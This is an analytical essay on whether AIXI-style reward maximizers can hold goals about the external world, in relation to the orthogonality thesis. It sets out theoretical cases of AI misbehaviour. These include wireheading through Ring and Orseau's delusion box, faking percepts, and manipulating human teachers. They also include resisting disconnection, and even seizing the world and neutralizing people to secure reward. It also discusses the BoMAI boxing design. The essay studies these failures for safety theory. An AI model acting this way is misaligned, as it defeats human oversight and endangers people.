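# Whether Reward-Maximizing Universal Agents Can Have Goals About the External World

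## Universal agents, reward signals and the orthogonality thesis

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. At every step, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, where reward is a number the agent receives through its inputs. It is the best-known universal agent, meaning an idealized agent that plans optimally under a prior (a starting assignment of probabilities) covering every computable environment. No real machine could run AIXI, but researchers study it because a formula determines its behaviour, so they can reason about an extremely intelligent agent without guessing how engineers might build one.

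The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal, however trivial. The stock example is a superintelligence whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. AIXI seems to offer an easy proof of the thesis, since one can attach its reward to paperclips or to anything else. Critics answer that the resulting agent would pursue the reward itself, and would take over its source if it could.

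Much here depends on whether the agent's goal is percept-directed or world-directed. An agent achieves a percept-directed goal if its inputs show the right thing, while achieving a world-directed goal depends on facts outside the inputs, whatever the inputs show. For example, a guard who wants the monitor to show a full warehouse has a percept-directed goal, and one who wants the warehouse to be full has a world-directed goal.

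### The loop of action and percept

In each cycle of the standard agent model, the agent sends an action to its environment and gets back a percept. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write the percept at time $t$ as a pair, $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$. Here $o_t$ is an observation, such as a camera image, and $r_t$ is a real number, the reward signal. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

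The reward is therefore part of the percept. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) describes a toy world with only four percepts: (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0), (hot, 0.3) and (roasting, 0.0). An agent in this world can learn that warm is good only from the number that comes with it. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives a slightly richer example. A player guesses how many heads two tossed fifty-cent coins will show and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are strongly biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and may change the guess.

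*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as a Turing machine, an abstract computer. The machine reads the agent's actions from an input tape and writes the observation and the reward on an output tape, so the same program produces both.

Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but this would limit each agent to a single goal. Explaining the goal in words would require the agent to understand language, and explanation has limited use even with a dog or a cat. So they added a channel from outside the agent with the simplest possible meaning, a number for how good the agent's current situation is. They granted that "in a sense its goal is fixed", since the agent always maximizes the reward it receives, but they did not think this limiting because anything may cause the reward, such as winning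 a game or solving a puzzle. They compared this to training an animal, whose goal is always the treat in a narrow sense, but in a broader sense is to perform whatever trick earns it.

### The AIXI formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines AIXI in one line. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles, the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

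The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here $q$ is an environment program, a computer program that serves as one hypothesis about where the percepts come from. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and $U(q, a_1..a_m)$ is the sequence of percepts that $q$ outputs in response to the agent's actions. The last sum runs over every program that reproduces the percepts received so far followed by one possible continuation. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1024 and an 11-bit program has half that.

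These weights go back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction. Solomonoff's prior assigns a string of data the probability that a universal machine fed random coin flips will output something beginning with that string. The flips spell out a particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs dominate, but every program that fits the data has nonzero weight. Many later papers, including Perrier's *Quantum AIXI* (2025), weight each environment $\nu$ as a whole by $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it.

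AIXI learns by elimination. Once a program's output disagrees with the history, AIXI drops the program from the sum and redistributes its weight among the others. This is a very fast way to learn. Leike and Hutter report that if a predictor that knew the true source of the data would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$.

The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. The program weights determine how likely each future is, but only the total reward ranks one future above another in the formula, so if AIXI has a goal, this total defines it.

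The agent plans using the alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ operations. In the last cycle, the sum averages over the percepts that might follow each action, and the maximum picks the action with the best average. Given that choice, the same calculation works for the cycle before, and so on back to the present. The two operations must alternate in time order because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the earlier percepts. Hutter compares this to minimax search in games, with an average over percepts replacing the opponent's best reply. Other versions of AIXI have no fixed lifetime and discount later rewards to keep the total finite.

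### A worked example

Suppose the agent can take action 0 or action 1, and only two environment programs fit its history. Program A, adapted from an example by Legg and Hutter, gives a reward equal to the action. Program B gives a reward of one minus the action. Let A be 3 bits long and B 5 bits (real programs would be far longer). Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to one.

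| | Reward under A (weight 0.8) | Reward under B (weight 0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

With one cycle left to live, AIXI takes action 1.

A second cycle shows why the order of the operations matters. The best plan fixed in advance is to take action 1 twice, which earns 2 under A and nothing under B, for an expected total of 1.6. AIXI can do better by adapting to the first reward. If that reward is 0, program A is inconsistent with the history and drops out, and the agent switches to action 0. Starting with action 1 then earns 2 under A and 1 under B, for an expected total of $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$.

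Action 1 could stand for making a paperclip, with program A describing a factory whose inspector pays for paperclips. It could also stand for printing a stamp, with the inspector paying for stamps. The table is the same in both cases, and so is the choice, because it depends only on the weights of the programs and the rewards they output.

### AIXI as an upper bound

AIXI is incomputable, which means that no program can work out its actions in general. Perrier attributes this to its use of Kolmogorov complexity and its sum over all Turing machines. Limit computability is a weaker standard. It requires only a program whose guesses eventually settle on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter originally defined it, does not meet even this standard. One obstacle is that it is hard to determine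 whether two actions are exactly equal in value. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem, and with a reworked definition of value it is limit computable. Practical approximations are much weaker. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker and Pacman by trial and error without being given the rules.

Current work treats AIXI as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), places it at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence, a point that real systems can only approach. The report measures intelligence by an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. By construction, no agent scores higher than AIXI on this measure, although a specialist may well beat it in a particular environment.

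How intelligent AIXI is depends on its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent learning from reward, but describes a case where a bad universal prior makes it fail. Under a "dogmatic" prior, the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever, so it may never depart from that policy and find out that it was wrong. This matters little to the dispute about goals, which requires only that some universal agent be very intelligent, and an agent with a less perverse prior is.

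### Reward signals and utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI covers only agents that maximize a reward signal from outside. Decision theory usually works with a more general utility function, which the agent itself uses to score outcomes. In their version of AIXI, the percept need not contain a reward. A function $u$ assigns a number to each history, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected value of $u$. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which $u$ is the (discounted) sum of the rewards in the history.

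In a version of the four-temperature toy world without the numbers, the agent receives only the words. One agent's utility function might give 1.0 to warm, and another's might give 1.0 to cold. These two agents could receive identical percepts and try to bring about opposite things. Getting the same contrast from two copies of AIXI requires changing the number that arrives with the word "cold", which changes the environment.

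Legg and Hutter noticed that it is odd for the environment to supply the reward. Strictly speaking, they wrote, reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, and in humans that interpretation is innate, like the pain of touching something hot. This suggests that reward should perhaps belong to the agent, but an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless. They thought the most accurate model would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they made the goal system part of the environment, so whatever distinguishes a paperclip task from a stamp task lies outside the agent.

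Moving the scoring inside the agent does not by itself make its goal about the external world, because a function of the history still depends only on the agent's actions and inputs.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For somebody who saves money to buy a boat, money is an instrumental goal. The distinction matters because agents with very different final goals can pursue the same means. For example, Bostrom argues that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would have reason to preserve itself, since it can usually do more for its goal if it still exists. An observer can therefore infer little about an agent's final goal from behaviour of this kind.

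The orthogonality thesis concerns final goals only. In Bostrom's words, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This deliberately thin definition leaves open whether a fully rational being would have to care about morality, since an agent might lack that sort of rationality and still plan very well. His examples include an artificial intelligence that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

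Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. Armstrong makes this reading explicit in *General Purpose Intelligence*, where he restates the thesis as the claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, so long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky does the same in *Orthogonality Thesis*, where he states it as a claim about the whole space of designs, beginning "there exists at least one possible agent such that". Such a claim does not establish anything about every design, or about the designs that people are likely to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the practical conclusion that a system's skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee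 that it will care about human welfare.

Some objections therefore do not refute the thesis in this form. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate, whereas in living things the two evolved together and an organism learns what it needs to survive. That may be a good reason to expect certain goals in minds that evolved this way, but it does not show that a mind with other goals is impossible.

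The orthogonality thesis can be defended with an existence proof, which specifies an agent that is highly intelligent and has the final goal in question. Armstrong uses AIXI because it is about as intelligent as any agent could be, but whether it can have the required goal is in doubt. Yudkowsky, who defends the thesis, concedes that AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that the design would be hard to rework so that it cares about diamonds in the environment. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* goes further and argues that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks, because it eventually hijacks its reward. This conclusion rests on Ring and Orseau's work on agents with a "delusion box", a device for rewriting their own inputs.

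To switch AIXI from making paperclips to making stamps, one changes what earns it a high reward. Its prior, its planning and the sum of rewards in its equation stay the same. If only the trigger for the reward can vary, it is unclear whether changing it changes the agent's goal.

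## What an agent does when it can rewrite its own inputs

An agent that wants reward and an agent that wants paperclips will behave alike as long as making paperclips is the only way to earn reward. We can tell them apart only by giving the agent a way to get the reward without making paperclips. Yudkowsky argued in 2003 that AIXI, given such a choice, would find ways to control its own reward channel and then stop doing what its users had tried to train it to do. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalized a similar idea and extended it to agents that receive no reward.

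### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau start from a universal agent modeled on AIXI. It has a prior, a utility function over histories, and a horizon function that sets how much each future step counts. The agent takes the action with the highest expected total utility, weighted by the horizon function. They then vary the utility and horizon functions to get four agents that differ in what they maximize but learn and plan in the same way.

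They then divide the environment in two. The inner environment contains whatever an ordinary environment would contain, such as a factory or a warehouse. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. At step $t$ the inner environment sends out $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o$ is the whole percept, including any reward. At the start, $d$ is the identity function.

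The agent chooses this function itself. Its action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box to run and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. A warehouse guard with this power could order a delivery and, in the same action, set the monitor to show full shelves whatever the camera records.

The word "delusion" is a little misleading. The agent's history includes its actions as well as its percepts, and therefore every program it has sent to the box. The agent can thus know that its own program is producing what it sees. The important question is whether this knowledge affects its choices.

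The delusion box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they arrive, such as taping a photograph over a camera lens or reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. Ring and Orseau contrast this with a more familiar failure. If a designer rewards a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping that it will explore, the robot soon learns that it can do both by driving in circles. A better reward rule might fix that robot, but it would not stop an agent with a delusion box, because the agent can replace the output of any rule.

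### The reward-seeking agent

The reward-seeking agent's utility at each step is the reward it receives at that step, and it weights the next $m$ steps equally. AIXI is the special case that uses the simplicity-weighted prior. Ring and Orseau claim in Statement 1 that the reward-seeking agent will use the box to maximize its utility, since it can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

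It will not do so until it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to this, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects per step if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Suppose it tries to use the box. It gets 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if not, so it can expect at least $P$. Now suppose it leaves the box alone. It gets $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if not, so it can expect at most $Pr + (1 - P)$. Using the box is certain to be the better choice once

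$$P > Pr + 1 - P, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

The threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, for an agent that averages 0.5 by honest work, and 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for one that averages 0.9. The second agent has more to lose if there is no box, so it needs to be more confident that there is one. But the threshold is below 1 whenever $r$ is below 1, so only an agent that already expects perfect reward has nothing to gain.

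These figures are upper limits because the calculation makes the guesses least favorable to using the box. It assumes that an agent gets no reward from trying to use a box that isn't there, and perfect reward from honest work in a world without one. If honest work earned $r$ in both worlds, the agent would switch to the box as soon as $P$ exceeded $r$, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

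Hibbard (2012) restates the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* and adds that the agent can push $P$ arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. He also points out that the argument is not specific to AIXI. It holds for any prior over histories, so replacing the simplicity weights does not remove the problem. More careful self-improvement does not remove it either. Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile, would also use the box.

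Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, which means gaining high reward by controlling the reward signal or its sensors instead of doing the intended task. The name goes back to an experiment James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Rats could press a bar to send current into the reward centre of their own brains, and they neglected eating to do so. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the delusion box a precise analogy to this experiment for reward-seeking agents. The experiment has no exact counterpart for agents without a reward signal, but he thinks the box is the natural way to extend the idea to them.

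### The goal-seeking agent

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is a more important case for the orthogonality thesis than a reward-maximizing agent, because it receives no reward. When an agent's only aim is to maximize a number supplied from outside, its pursuit of that number is unsurprising and could reasonably be blamed on the reward. The goal-seeking agent's designer instead chooses a goal and writes it into the utility function, which equals 1 at the step when the agent achieves the goal and 0 at every other step. The agent can achieve the goal only once, and each step of delay halves its value, so success after $n$ steps is worth $2^{-n}$.

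The model places one important restriction on the goal. Whether the agent has achieved it depends only on the observations so far:

$$u(h) = g(o_1, \ldots, o_{|h|})$$

Statement 2 is that this agent will also use the box. Suppose the shortest series of observations that counts as success has $s$ steps, and that producing such a series without the box takes $l$ steps. Faking success is worth at least $P \times 2^{-s}$, because the fake works if the box exists. The real route is worth at most $2^{-l}$ whether or not there is a box. Faking is therefore better once

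$$P > 2^{\,s - l}.$$

Suppose the goal is to see a machine make a paperclip. The agent could fake this with three camera images, while building and running the machine would take ten steps. Faking is then worth at least $P/8$ and the real route at most 1/1024, so the agent fakes success whenever $P$ exceeds 1/128, or just under 0.8%. It would therefore try to use the box even if it were 99% sure the box didn't exist.

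The threshold is so low because the agent is extremely impatient, and saving seven steps multiplies the value of success by 128. If faking saved only one step, the threshold would be 1/2. If faking took as long as achieving the goal, the threshold would be 1 and the agent would have no reason to cheat under this argument. Few goals are likely to have this protection, since making a picture of a factory, for example, takes less work than building one.

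The designer had a free choice of $g$. It could have been about paperclips, stamps or grains of sand, which is the variety that AIXI seemed to lack. The choice even affects how an agent uses the box, since a paperclip-seeker would program it to show paperclips and a stamp-seeker would program it to show stamps. But neither agent has a goal that is about paperclips or stamps themselves. The function assigns its 1 to a certain series of images, and the images are worth just as much if the box made them. What the designer can choose freely, then, is a percept-directed goal. (A utility function that also depended on the agent's actions could distinguish a box that the agent had programmed from one it had left alone.)

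The reward-seeker needs to overwrite only one number, its reward, and can leave the rest of the percept unchanged, so it still sees the world as it is. The goal-seeker has to replace the images themselves and can then no longer see the world. For this reason, Ring and Orseau think the goal-seeker more closely resembles a human drug user, whereas the reward-seeker keeps both its ability to reason and its information about the world.

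### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input and 0 each time it is wrong. According to Statement 3, this agent also uses the box, though one might hope that it would study the world closely to predict it.

The reason is that discovering the box takes fewer mistakes than learning the inner environment. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight of environment programs. If the true program has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the agent may make about 100 errors before its predictions settle down, and in a complicated world it makes many more. Finding out that there is a box takes fewer errors because many programs contain one, and their combined weight is greater than that of the true program alone. Once programs with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent can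 program the box to output something simple, such as an endless string of zeros. After that it need never make another mistake, and it never learns anything more about the inner environment.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

The knowledge-seeking agent is close to the opposite. Its utility is $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environment programs still consistent with the history $h$. It tries to minimize this weight $m$ steps in the future, so it tries to rule out as many programs as it can. It learns most from inputs it did not expect.

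Such an agent gains little from a delusion box. Suppose four programs remain, each with weight 0.05, and all four contain a delusion box but have different inner environments. If the agent fills its inputs with zeros, all four programs predict the zeros, so it rules out none of them and their total weight stays at 0.2. If it observes the inner environment instead, it may rule out three of them and reduce the total to 0.05. It prefers to observe because $-0.05$ is greater than $-0.2$.

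Statement 4 is weaker than the other three. Ring and Orseau claim only that the *optimal* knowledge-seeking agent, which already knows the true environment when it plans, will not *consistently* use the box. This does not rule out occasional use, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They still conclude that, of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeker behaves as its designers intended, and they suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

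However, the knowledge-seeker gives only limited support to the orthogonality thesis. An existence proof has to cover more or less any final goal, and this agent has just one. Its formula has no term where a designer could specify a different goal, such as making paperclips. Hibbard similarly objects that the agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialized, whereas people will want to build agents for many purposes.

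It is also doubtful that even this one goal is about the external world. The weight $\rho(h)$ depends only on the history, so the agent succeeds when its inputs have ruled out many programs. It avoids the box because inputs it has programmed cannot surprise it, not because they are false. An agent like this might well settle for some other source of inputs that was endlessly surprising but otherwise worthless.

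Something similar happened in experiments by Aslanides (2016), reported in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis that implements small versions of AIXI and its relatives in JavaScript. Aslanides placed several knowledge-seeking agents in a gridworld, a simple maze of square tiles. Two of them sought unpredictable inputs, as Ring and Orseau's agent does, and became "hooked on noise", staying near a source of random inputs instead of exploring. A third agent, which sought expected information gain, was not distracted, because it could tell that it would learn nothing from pure noise. In one set of runs, this agent explored nearly 99% of the maze on average within 200 steps, compared with about 87% and 73% for the noise-seekers. The details of the utility function therefore matter a great deal even when the goal is simply to learn.

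### A demonstration of wireheading

Aslanides also built a maze in which the agent's ordinary task is to find a dispenser, a tile that gives reward at random intervals. Another tile lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once the agent has stepped on it, every later percept contains a reward of roughly $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle safely.

The agent plans six steps ahead. At first it explores normally and looks for the dispenser. As soon as the special tile comes within six steps, it abandons the search and goes straight there. Afterwards every action brings the same enormous reward, so the agent has no incentive to do anything useful.

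This is fairly weak evidence, because Aslanides designed the maze to illustrate wireheading and the result was never much in doubt. The agent headed for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have predicted what the tile would do. The tile's reward was also so large that the agent could not match it without wireheading. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, later started from AIXI and ran experiments on agents that are less cleanly separated from their environments.

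The agent's utility function stayed the same throughout the run, but the agent appeared to be seeking the dispenser until the shortcut became available. An observer who saw only the first part of the run could not have known that the dispenser was never its goal.

### Why the agent does not become passive

Dewey (2011) points out in a footnote to *Learning What to Value* that an agent in control of its reward signal would still have reason to act to protect that signal. The agent in the demonstration can sit still because nothing in its maze can take the reward away, but in the real world something could.

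For example, suppose the agent has fixed its reward at the maximum and then learns that an asteroid will destroy its hardware in ten years. The impact would end the reward, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. It might take over some factories, build a rocket and coat the asteroid in reflective material so that sunlight pushes it off course. It could then go back to collecting its reward until the next threat. The agent would have the same reason to stop a person who planned to unplug the machine, and that would probably be easier than diverting an asteroid.

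Even a small risk of being disconnected is enough to motivate the agent to prevent it. If the agent looks a million steps ahead and sees a 1% chance that somebody will disconnect it halfway through, its expected loss is 5,000 units of reward. In Ring and Orseau's model, it may not have to give up any reward to prevent this. Its action has two parts, so the box can keep giving it a reward of 1 at every step while it acts on the inner environment, which it can still see. When Ring and Orseau later let the environment overwrite the agent's code, they argue that the optimal reward-seeker acts just like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

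*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes the extreme case, in which a sufficiently capable reward-seeker could take over the world, neutralize everyone who could threaten its dominance, and then give itself maximum reward for the rest of its lifetime. An agent that wireheads can therefore still act very ambitiously, but only as a means to reward. It would deflect an asteroid for the sake of its reward, whether its makers had tried to train it to produce paperclips or stamps.

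### How far the result holds

Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. Hibbard agrees with this caution, saying that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. For the reward-seeker, the core of the argument hardly needs a proof, because an agent that maximizes expected reward will by definition use the box if it expects more reward from the box than from anything else. The weaker part is the claim that a real or ideal agent will come to expect this.

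At first, the agent does not know that one of the two parts of its actions programs a delusion box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as the argument requires. AIXI is not guaranteed to do this, since earlier work by Orseau showed that it does not always explore enough to find the best policy. A dogmatic prior can even stop it from exploring at all. Aslanides gave an agent such a prior, under which the squares next to it were very probably traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step forever if it fell into a trap, but only 1 per step if it waited in the corner. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and never found out. A prior that made tampering with sensors look equally disastrous could keep AIXI from ever using a delusion box.

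AIXI therefore may not seize its reward in every environment and under every prior. But this doesn't mean that AIXI cares about paperclips. An agent that avoids the box because of a false belief would use it if the belief changed, just as a thief who thinks a safe is empty may leave it alone. The bad prior changes the agent's estimate of where reward comes from but leaves its utility function the same.

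Hutter (2003) had a different reason to doubt that AIXI would wirehead. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he acknowledged that an intelligent agent might raise its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. If there were no humans to manipulate and the reward served the agent's survival, AIXI might tamper with the signal directly. He expected it to resist because tampering was unlikely to help it survive in the long run, and he compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs.

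The comparison with drug use works only if tampering reduces the agent's future reward. A drug damages the user's health and judgment, which gives a foresighted person reason to avoid it. The delusion box leaves a reward-seeker still able to observe, reason and defend itself. AIXI would avoid a particular way of tampering if it were dangerous, but it would then have strong reason to look for a safer one.

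A more promising response is to change the agent's circumstances so that it gains nothing by taking over the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, proposes a design called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The box is a sealed room containing the computer and a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room.

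BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize the reward for the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator opens the door, and by then it has received all of that reward. It could perhaps print something that leads the operator to act for it outside, but the results would come too late to affect its reward. The asteroid would not affect its choices either, unless the impact were due before the episode ended.

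The agent can still be capable under this restriction. In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions, and BoMAI learns from the results. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it consults the mentor less and less often. They expect it to do far better than any human. Their safety result relies on a further assumption about BoMAI's models of the world, and it holds only with high probability and in the limit, after the agent has had time to learn. Like AIXI, BoMAI would require far too much computation to build.

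The design also leaves the agent's goal unchanged. The operator still types in the reward, so a reward-maximizing agent could try to persuade the operator to type a high number, the kind of manipulation Hutter warned about in 2003. If the room contained a delusion box, Ring and Orseau's inequality would apply to BoMAI just as it does to AIXI, because the box would deliver reward within the episode. The operator can give BoMAI a cancer research problem in one episode and an engineering question in the next, and in both it will maximize the number the operator types.

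## Whether reward maximizers given different tasks have different final goals

An operator who gives BoMAI a cancer problem on Monday and an engineering problem on Tuesday has changed its task, but it is harder to say whether the operator has also changed its final goal. A well-known argument for the orthogonality thesis depends on the answer. The argument uses AIXI as an existence proof that an intelligent agent can have almost any final goal, which works only if giving AIXI a new task gives it a new final goal. Otherwise AIXI has the same final goal whatever its task, and one goal is far too few to support the thesis.

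### Armstrong's argument and its correction

In a draft paper posted online in 2012, Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treated any goal as equivalent to maximizing some utility function. He described AIXI as the best possible utility maximizer and added that it would work for whatever utility function one plugged into it. A designer could have it maximize paperclips, stamps or anything else, so the thesis seemed "trivially true" in this extreme theoretical case.

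A commenter replied that this was false, because AIXI as Hutter defined it can maximize only a reward channel. A designer could make it maximize other functions of its sensory data, but could not make it maximize the number of paperclips in the world without major rewriting. AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs that may describe the world in any terms. One program might track atoms while another tracks boxes on shelves, so a designer has no fixed place in them to look up the number of paperclips. Armstrong thanked the commenter and promised to see what he could rescue.

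Armstrong published the final version in *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2013, with a more careful argument. He now says that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so that the agent is rewarded only for bringing about the states of the world that the goal calls for. AIXI is the best of the "reward signal maximisers", and it works for any such signal. In a footnote, he notes that measuring a goal raises the symbol grounding problem (how symbols inside a machine come to refer to things outside it), but he sets this aside. The final version describes the thesis as "true" in the theoretical case, rather than "trivially true" as before.

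The new wording describes AIXI correctly but leaves a gap in the argument. Every measurable goal has a matching reward signal, and AIXI will maximize any reward signal. The conclusion that AIXI can have every measurable goal follows only if maximizing a signal that matches a goal is the same as having that goal. Better measurement would not close this gap. Even if a counter reported exactly how many paperclips were in a warehouse as long as nobody interfered with it, AIXI would interfere if it could, because a counter stuck at a billion would give it more reward than an accurate one. The reward would keep matching the number of paperclips only if the counter stayed accurate whatever AIXI did.

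### The case for a single goal

The simplest reason to think that all copies of AIXI share a goal is that they all maximize the same quantity, the sum of future rewards. This sum appears in AIXI's equation whether an inspector rewards it for paperclips or for stamps. Hutter counts it as a merit of AIXI that it is "completely and essentially uniquely defined", whereas he regards the theory of subjective expected utility as only a partial specification. AIXI's definition therefore leaves no goal for the designer to fill in.

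A reward maximizer gets its task from its environment. Genewein and colleagues describe an environment as a combination of dynamics (how the world changes and what the agent perceives of it) and a reward function, which assigns a number to each change of state and action. AIXI knows neither at the start, so it has to learn that making paperclips is rewarded, just as it has to learn which way a door opens. If one copy of AIXI is about to start work in a paperclip factory and another in a stamp factory, the two copies are internally identical. Swapping them before they start would not change how either factory runs.

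To make a different point, Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. He infers that there could also be an agent that makes paperclips "without being paid, because paperclips are what it wants". AIXI in the paperclip factory resembles the people who take the aliens' money, because it would work just as hard at making stamps for the same reward.

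Dewey concludes in *Learning What to Value* that reinforcement learning, applied in the real world, can define only agents whose final goal is to maximize expected reward. Since people do not share this goal, Dewey expects the actions of such agents to conflict often with human goals. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* excludes reinforcement learners from its discussion of AI goals on the same grounds, and considers only systems whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs.

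Wyeth and Hutter also distinguish tasks from final goals. They say that AIXI's prior can encode essentially arbitrary tasks, but that AIXI would arguably seek power whatever form of reward its creators chose. They therefore think it reasonable to look for "a more general class of agents whose terminal goals are parameterized". They would have little reason to look for such agents if changing AIXI's task already changed its terminal (final) goal.

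Even Armstrong's published paper contains an idea very close to the reader's complaint about AIXI. One of his tricks for controlling a superintelligence is to give it goals in a fictional world that we control, "such as a game or a reward channel", and then offer it favours there in exchange for advice about the real world. On this view, an agent that cares about its reward channel does not care about the real world for its own sake.

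### The case for different goals

On the other hand, two copies of AIXI can want incompatible things. Suppose they share a power supply that can keep only one of their reward signals at the maximum. Each would try to get the power for its own signal. One could say that the copies have the same goal, to maximize their own reward, or that they have different goals, because each wants a different signal to be at the maximum.

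A reward maximizer that makes paperclips and one that makes stamps do differ in their goals, since each wants reward for itself. But this difference doesn't come from their tasks, because two agents that both made paperclips would fight over power just as hard. The orthogonality thesis requires variety in what agents pursue, while these agents both pursue reward and differ only in who receives it.

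A designer can get more variety by changing how the agent's inputs turn into reward. For example, if the agent calculates its own reward from a camera image, the designer can choose a rule that favours images of paperclips or one that favours images of stamps. Hibbard's notation allows for this, because he writes AIXI as one setting of a general agent whose prior, utility function and weighting of time are all adjustable. AIXI's utility function is based on reward. Replacing it with different functions gives agents that rank the same histories differently, and it is hard to deny that their final goals differ.

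The goals are still percept-directed, however. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had a freely chosen goal of this sort, and it faked its images whenever that was easier. Such goals support a limited version of the orthogonality thesis, in which a highly intelligent agent can want its inputs to look almost any way. They do not show that there could be an agent like Bostrom's, which wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, because that agent could fail by miscounting even if its display showed a perfect result.

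One can also argue from behaviour. An AIXI rewarded by a paperclip inspector will fill a warehouse with paperclips, and one rewarded by a stamp inspector will fill it with stamps, as long as neither can tamper with its reward signal. The factory's owner might reasonably say that these machines have different goals, and might not care what they would do with a delusion box that nobody intends to build.

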